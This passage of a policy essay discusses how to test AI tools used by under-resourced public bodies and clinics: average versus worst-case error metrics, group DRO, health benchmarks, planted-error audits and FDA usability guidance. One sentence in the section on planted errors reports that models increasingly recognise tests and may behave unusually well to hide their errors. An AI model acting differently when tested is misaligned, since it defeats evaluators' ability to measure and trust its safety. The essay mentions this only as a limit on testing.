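Defenders of legal duties have a good answer to Green, which is that such duties are how public services get money. A caseworker's request for two weeks of training competes for funding with repairs to potholes and school roofs. If the law requires a trained overseer, the head of finance has to find the money or tell the council that it cannot use the system. On this view, an oversight rule that towns cannot yet meet is still useful, because it exposes the shortage and gives staff, unions and applicants something to enforce. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights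 agency, defends the law on broader grounds. After interviews with developers, deployers and experts in five countries, it welcomed simpler rules as long as they did not weaken fundamental rights.

The weakness of this argument is that a duty doesn't come with funding. A town with one caseworker may not have other funds to draw on, as a rich city does. Tromsø's policy already required staff to check all AI text, but the municipality had not trained them. A legal duty is stronger than an internal policy only if somebody enforces it, and the EU has just delayed this one, partly because the enforcers were not ready.

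There is little evidence on whether small deployers could comply. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents that set out how public bodies should check AI. The documents describe plenty of training, guidance and advice, but do not show whether any organisation has enough staff, time or expertise to do the checks. The Act requires governments to give their regulators adequate resources, and some regulators have begun to help deployers. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14 called *Human oversight guideline*. A town can learn from such a guide what a competent overseer should know, but it still has to find and pay one.

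Sharing an overseer among towns looks like the most practical solution. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications from ten towns would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The overseer could also test the system on all ten towns' records, much as small American hospitals could test predictive models together. This person would know less about local families than each town's own caseworker, and would need clear authority to overrule all ten towns. National governments would probably have to pay at least part of the salary, since a town that skips oversight saves money while the harm falls on its applicants.

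The delay lets researchers test whether the legal duty itself brings in money and training. Towns that buy a system first sold after 2 December 2027 will have to meet the duties immediately, while those with older systems may have until August 2030. Researchers could compare how much the two groups spend on training and how many planted errors their caseworkers catch. Richer towns may buy newer systems, so the comparison would have to account for wealth. If the towns with newer systems do no better, a law that only assigns responsibility is probably not enough, and governments would have a stronger reason to fund overseers directly.

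## Whether safety tests should target the weakest setting

The AI Act will require developers to test high-risk systems, but Yorke found that the EU's rules leave them important choices about what to measure and what result is acceptable. British guidance relies more on public bodies to check their own use of AI. The choice of what to measure can change a result considerably. When Yorke dropped the questions on which configurations of GPT-4o disagreed, one configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although none of its answers had changed.

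A developer could average a benefits system's results over all its customers and never learn how well it works in a town with one caseworker. Testing it in that town would give a more cautious estimate of its safety. But a system that fails the test there might still be better than what the town has now.

### Four targets for a test

In the opening example, strong reviewers let through errors in 0.1 percent of their documents and weak reviewers in 1.4 percent. The weak reviewers handle a fifth of all documents. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.5 percent. The average is

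(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 1.4%) = 0.36%.

The product meets the limit on average, but the weak offices exceed it almost three times over.

A regulator could also look at the average rate of uncaught errors in the worst few percent of uses. This requires knowing how the weak offices differ from each other. Suppose some of them handle 5,000 documents and check none, while the others handle 15,000 and catch 40 percent of errors. Together, the weak offices still catch 30 percent of errors, but in the worst 5 percent of uses every AI error gets through, leaving errors in 2 percent of those documents.

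Finally, the regulator could weight errors by the harm they do. An error might do twice as much harm in a weak office as in a strong one because nobody there will correct it later. In the table, w is a setting's share of all uses, r is its rate of undetected errors, and h is the harm of one such error relative to one in a strong office.

| Target | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | sum of w × r over all settings | 0.36% |
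| Worst group | largest r | 1.4% |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | mean of r over the worst 5 percent of uses | 2.0% |
| Harm-weighted average | sum of w × r × h over all settings | 0.64 |

The harm-weighted figure of 0.64 means that 100 documents do as much harm, on average, as 0.64 undetected errors in a strong office, so it is not a percentage of documents. If the regulator applied the limit of 0.5 to this figure, the product would fail whenever an error did more than 1.5 times as much harm in a weak office as in a strong one.

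The average is the right figure for predicting the total number of errors that will get through, as long as the mix of users stays the same. The worst-group figure shows what the worst-served people face, but it depends on how the tester draws the groups. It is 1.4 percent if all the weak offices form one group and 2 percent if the offices that check nothing form a separate group. Averaging the worst few percent avoids drawing groups but requires knowing the rate in each office. Weighting errors by harm comes closest to what a regulator presumably cares about, but it requires judging how much worse one error is than another.

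### Errors that add up and errors that spread

Some systems are only as strong as their weakest link, but others are not. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the cases in 1983, and Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He illustrates them with a city wall. In the case economists call total effort, the city's safety depends on all the builders' work added together. In the weakest link case, it depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point. In the best shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

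When a clinic misses a dangerous drug combination, patients in the next town are no worse off, so the national harm is the sum of the harm in each clinic. Preventing ten such errors reduces that total by the same amount whether the clinic is good or bad. A regulator who wants to reduce the total should therefore concentrate on weak clinics only if most of the errors happen there or are cheaper to prevent there.

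Courts are closer to a weakest link because judges rely on earlier rulings. In the Indian insolvency case, an appellate tribunal repeated six authorities from the ruling below without noticing that they were invented or misquoted. Suppose 50 courts publish their rulings in a shared database. In any year, 49 of them each have a 1 percent chance of adding an invented precedent, and the last has a 50 percent chance. The chance that the database stays clean is

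0.99⁴⁹ × 0.5 = 31%.

Bringing the weak court up to the standard of the others would raise this to about 61 percent, while making the other 49 courts perfect would raise it only to 50 percent. Varian also shows that adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since the worst of many tends to be worse than the worst of a few.

The comparison is not exact even in courts, because one invented precedent does not ruin a whole body of law and a later judge may catch it. Cornes (2007) studies such intermediate cases, called "weaker-link", in which the worst contributions count for more than the others but do not alone decide the outcome. Reviewers who check the same document one after another are closer to the "best-shot" case, since one good reviewer can stop an error that everyone else missed.

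The distinction also affects who should be liable. When efforts add up, Varian finds that a fine works best on whoever can prevent failures most cheaply. For clinics that may well be the developer, who can improve a model once for everybody. In a weakest-link system, every participant should have to meet a minimum standard of care and pay only for falling short of it. Every court, however small, would then have to look up its citations. But Varian assumes that people respond to fines, and an understaffed court may be unable to.

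### Reasons to test the weakest setting

Strong institutions can catch some AI errors themselves. The University of Michigan had the data and researchers to discover that Epic's sepsis model performed badly. An independent rural hospital usually has neither, so a developer's test under rural conditions would give it information it could not get alone.

Detection bias strengthens this argument. Errors in a strong office tend to be discovered after a product's release, and the developer can then fix them. For a weak office, a test before release may be the only time anyone measures the errors.

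An average can also become outdated even if the product stays the same. In the opening example, the average would exceed 0.5 percent once weak offices handled more than about 31 percent of the documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with over half in some countries. An average over today's users gives these regions little weight, so it will become a worse guide as AI spreads there.

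Fairness is also an argument for targeting the weakest setting. If a safety test averages results across hospitals, fewer errors for patients at a rich hospital can offset more errors at a poor one. The patients at the poor hospital get nothing in return and seldom had any say in which software it bought.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims should require stricter evidence the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failures are. If a few rare failures cause most of the harm, average performance is weak evidence of safety. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, only four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

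Navaie is mainly concerned about catastrophes, such as people losing control of advanced AI. The argument applies better to a missed drug interaction that could kill a patient than to a benefits letter that the town can correct the next week. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe. A product that passes in the weakest known setting could still fail in a weaker one that nobody has tested.

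### Worst-case methods that leave out the reviewer

Machine-learning researchers have studied worst groups for years, mostly to improve how they train models. Standard training reduces a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. A method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, reduces the largest of the groups' losses:

worst-group loss = max(average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, ...).

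Training then concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on three tasks. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. The other tasks were recognising hair colour and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

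Group DRO alone clearly helped with only one of the three tasks. The models had learned nearly every training example perfectly, including those in the smallest groups, so there was little loss left to reduce. Group DRO worked on all three tasks when the researchers also stopped training early, before the models could memorise the examples.

| Task | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
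|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence logic | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy improved a lot in the worst groups, but the bird model's overall error rate rose from 2.7 to 6.8 percent. Most of that increase was unnecessary, because another way of limiting memorisation kept the overall error rate to 3.4 percent, with 84.6 percent accuracy in the worst group. Still, if every error does the same harm and the harms add up, even a small rise in total errors needs a justification, such as fairness to the worst group.

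In medicine, the best-known worst-case score comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An LLM checks which criteria an answer meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that an answer's score is its points divided by the maximum possible, and the overall result is the average across conversations.

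The points are a kind of harm weighting, but good advice can offset dangerous advice. Suppose a conversation has 20 positive points available. An answer that earns all 20 but loses 10 for a dangerous suggestion scores 50 percent. A safe answer that leaves out half of the useful advice gets the same score, though a clinic would probably much prefer it.

HealthBench's worst-case score counts only the worst of several answers a model gives to the same question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance drops by a third on this measure. The size of the drop depends on the number of attempts. A model that gives a bad answer 5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of giving at least one in ten attempts. A patient who asks once faces the 5 percent risk, so the average score is a better guide to how many patients will get a bad answer. The worst-case score is more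 useful for finding questions on which a model is unreliable.

Newer health benchmarks still mostly report averages. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares models on five of them, all of which use mean scores or success rates. CHI-Bench, for example, runs each case three times and gives a model a third of the credit if it succeeds only once, whereas a worst-of-three score would give it none.

Some researchers also report results for the hardest questions separately. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested seven current models on HealthBench's 610 mental-health conversations. The models averaged 58 to 63 percent overall, but 32 to 42 percent on a hard subset of 119 conversations. Scoring the hard subset is close to averaging each model's worst fifth of results, except that every model gets the same subset, which may not contain the conversations it handles worst.

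None of these methods would detect the problem in the opening example. The model makes errors in 2 percent of documents in both groups, so training it on the worst group or asking it each question ten times would reveal no difference between them. The groups differ only in their reviewers, so only a test that includes reviewers can measure the difference.

### Finding the weakest setting

A developer who wants to test the weakest setting has to know where it is. Error logs are a poor guide because of detection bias, since institutions that are less able to check for errors tend to record fewer of them. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot also may not know that a village council uses it.

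Small samples can also make one setting look weakest by chance. Suppose 20 offices all let through errors in 1.4 percent of their documents, and auditors check 500 documents in each. They should find about seven documents with errors per office on average, but the worst office will typically have about 12, or 2.4 percent, and the best only two or three. A tester who reported the worst office's rate would make the product look much worse than it is, and a second audit would probably single out a different office.

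Differences in grading can also make the wrong group look worst. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* tested two models on 30 HealthBench conversations in six languages. An LLM graded the English answers, while medical experts graded all the others. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 44 percent in English and 69 percent in Korean, and a test aimed at its worst group would have focused on English. Among the five expert-graded languages, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored lowest in French and the other model, DeepSeek-R1, scored lowest in Yoruba.

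*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a similar distortion in Spanish. HealthBench's criteria are in English, and models often got higher marks for answering a Spanish question in English than in Spanish. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average mark of the Spanish answers. A low score in a language can therefore come from the grading as well as from the model.

Planting errors finds weak review more efficiently than auditing ordinary documents, because most ordinary documents contain no error to catch. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors would find 15 or more of 20 planted errors in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to distinguish very weak review from good review, though too few to measure the detection rate precisely.

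The tester still has to decide what conditions to reproduce. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose deciding this before anyone chooses a metric. A team interviews the people who will use the system or be affected by it, studies how they work, and writes a "Context Brief". The brief lists who makes which decision, what pressures they are under, how the system might influence them and what evidence is missing.

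Their invented example is a rail company that uses AI to rank job applicants. Its recruiters are short of time and have got used to trusting the top names on the list. The brief therefore calls for evidence that an accuracy score doesn't provide: how often recruiters overrule the ranking, whether anyone records it when they do, and whether they read the AI's summary before the application.

But the weakest institutions are the least able to write such a brief. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the expertise, and that their internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. A developer or regulator could instead write one brief for a typical small clinic and another for a typical small town. Tests based on these briefs would miss local differences, but they would reflect conditions in such places much better than a test in a teaching hospital.

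Testers also have to decide how to divide a limited budget. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this with 824 recorded runs of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. They gave each task an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. Their method estimates how often the agent fails each task and updates the estimate after every run. It tends to choose tasks with a high impact and a high or still uncertain risk of failure.

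| Method, with a budget of 50 runs | Share of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would find |
|---|---|
| Equal testing of all tasks | 25% |
| Ranking by impact and observed failure rate | 82% |
| The full adaptive method | 86% |

Most of the gain comes from testing more where failures are serious and have already occurred, which a small regulator could do with a spreadsheet. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. A regulator using this approach would first plant a few errors in every type of clinic, then test more heavily where staff miss dangerous ones.

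However, a test designed to find failures gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because it concentrates on settings where failures are likely. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against assuming that a rarely tested task is safe. A regulator would do well to keep part of the budget for a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate and may turn up a weak setting nobody had thought of. The experiment covered one airline benchmark and an older model, so the exact gains may not carry over to clinics.

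### Testing with the people who will use the product

Developers can object that they do not control their customers. A hospital may buy a system that works well with careful reviewers and then cut the reviewers' hours. If the developer had to assume the worst customer, who checks nothing, the rate of undetected errors would be the model's own error rate. That may be a sensible standard for a product sold to anyone without conditions, but it ignores the errors that other customers would catch by checking.

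The US approach to testing medical devices is a reasonable compromise. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that companies test whether people can use a device safely with at least 15 participants from each distinct population of users. Doctors and patients at home count as separate populations, as do any groups whose knowledge or tasks differ enough to affect how they use the device. Testing them separately lets companies see when patients have trouble with a device that doctors use safely.

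Test conditions should be realistic, with poor lighting or distractions if those are likely. Participants should get the same training as real users, then a break before the test, because people forget what they learn. The company's own employees should not normally take part. If participants make dangerous mistakes and the company proposes more training, it has to show that the extra training works.

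The FDA revised its human factors guidance for medical devices in August 2026, mostly to update its terms. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA still expects tests with representative users from each distinct population. The guidance is not binding, and it does not cover a council's chatbot or a court's research tool. But developers of AI tools could follow it voluntarily, for example by testing a clinical tool with nurses who see six patients an hour.

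These tests look for problems and do not measure how often they occur. The group size of 15 comes from a study of 60 software users, in which groups of 15 found 97 percent of the known problems on average and never less than 90 percent. A mistake that 5 percent of users make would have only a 54 percent chance of showing up in a group of 15. To estimate a detection rate, the developer could give each of the 15 reviewers 20 planted errors. The resulting 300 observations would give the average rate to within about 5 percentage points at best, and less precisely if the reviewers differed a lot.

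Planted errors are also useful when a model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes testing before release less reliable. A model can hide its own errors by behaving unusually well during a test, but this does not make a reviewer better at finding errors that the testers wrote.

FDA's rules on what companies must submit may fit AI less well. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) discusses software that detects lesions in the gut. If the company improves the algorithm without changing the screen or the intended users, it needs to submit only a short summary of its work on how people use the device. That saves effort for a minor update, but rarer errors are easier to miss, so when the algorithm becomes more accurate, doctors can catch a smaller share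 of its errors even if the screen looks the same.

A developer who has tested with different reviewers can tell customers what oversight the product needs. If the model's error rate is p and the limit on undetected errors is L, reviewers have to catch at least

1 − L/p

of the errors. With a limit of 0.5 percent, a model that errs in 2 percent of documents needs reviewers who catch 75 percent. A model with a 1 percent error rate needs reviewers who catch half, and one with a 0.5 percent error rate meets the limit without any review.

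The FDA similarly recommends that if a company does not design a device for people with certain limitations who would otherwise be likely to use it, the label should explain what abilities users need. Few clinics know their own detection rate, so an AI product's label would be more helpful if it described the test conditions. It could state that nurses who had five minutes and the full chart caught enough errors, but nurses who had one minute did not. A clinic that can spare only one minute would then know that it needs a different product or another reviewer.

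A customer can still ignore the label, so some conditions need enforcement. The developer could build them into the software or the contract, for example by requiring reviewers to open the chart before they approve a summary. A regulator could allow the product in weak settings only if an outside reviewer checks a random sample every month.

### The cost of withholding a useful tool

The strongest reason not to require a product to pass safety tests in the weakest setting is that people there may be worse off without it. In the opening example, weak offices using AI let through 280 errors in 20,000 cases. Suppose the same offices get 3 percent of cases wrong without AI, which is 600 errors. A regulator who enforced the 0.5 percent limit by banning the product there would cause 320 more errors.

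The regulator has other options, however, and a ban is the worst of those in the table.

| What the weak offices do | Error rate | Errors in 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | 3.0% | 600 |
| Use AI with their present reviewers | 1.4% | 280 |
| Use AI with reviewers who catch 75 percent of errors | 0.5% | 100 |
| Use AI with reviewers who catch 95 percent of errors | 0.1% | 20 |

The FDA already weighs benefits against risks in this way. Its guidance describes a test of a blood glucose meter in which several participants skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning but ignored it because they did not usually wipe first. The agency does not consider this a reason to keep the meter off the market, because a better design would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection.

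The calculation depends on the error rate without AI, which few institutions have measured. If the weak offices got only 1 percent of cases wrong on their own, they would make 200 errors, and a ban would prevent 80. If they would instead make 600 errors without AI and 280 with it, AI would do more harm overall only if each of its undetected errors was more than about 2.1 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That is possible if the tool makes the same dangerous error in many places at once.

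Measuring both rates by the same standard is difficult. In Nigeria, AI looked more useful to doctors who read the records than to physicians who had examined the patients, and in Kenya it improved the notes without clearly improving patients' health. A regulator who relied on the records alone might overestimate the harm of withholding the tool.

It is fair to compare an AI tool with the care or service that people would otherwise get, which may be none. A clinic with no doctor should not have to compare its tool with a specialist. But comparing AI with a very bad service can make regulators too easily satisfied, because almost anything would be an improvement. The weak offices are better off with 280 errors than with 600, and better review could still reduce the number to 100.

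Requiring better review is therefore the obvious middle course, provided that the offices can afford it. If a share s of their work goes back to being done without AI because some offices cannot meet the requirement, the total number of errors is

600s + 100(1 − s).

This exceeds 280 once s is above 36 percent. A requirement would prevent many errors if most weak offices could meet it, but would do more harm than no requirement if it drove more than about a third of their work away from AI. Before setting the rule, a regulator could ask a sample of these offices to try it for a few months and count how many give up the tool. If too many do, paying for reviewers or sharing them among offices would protect more people than lowering the standard or enforcing it with a ban.
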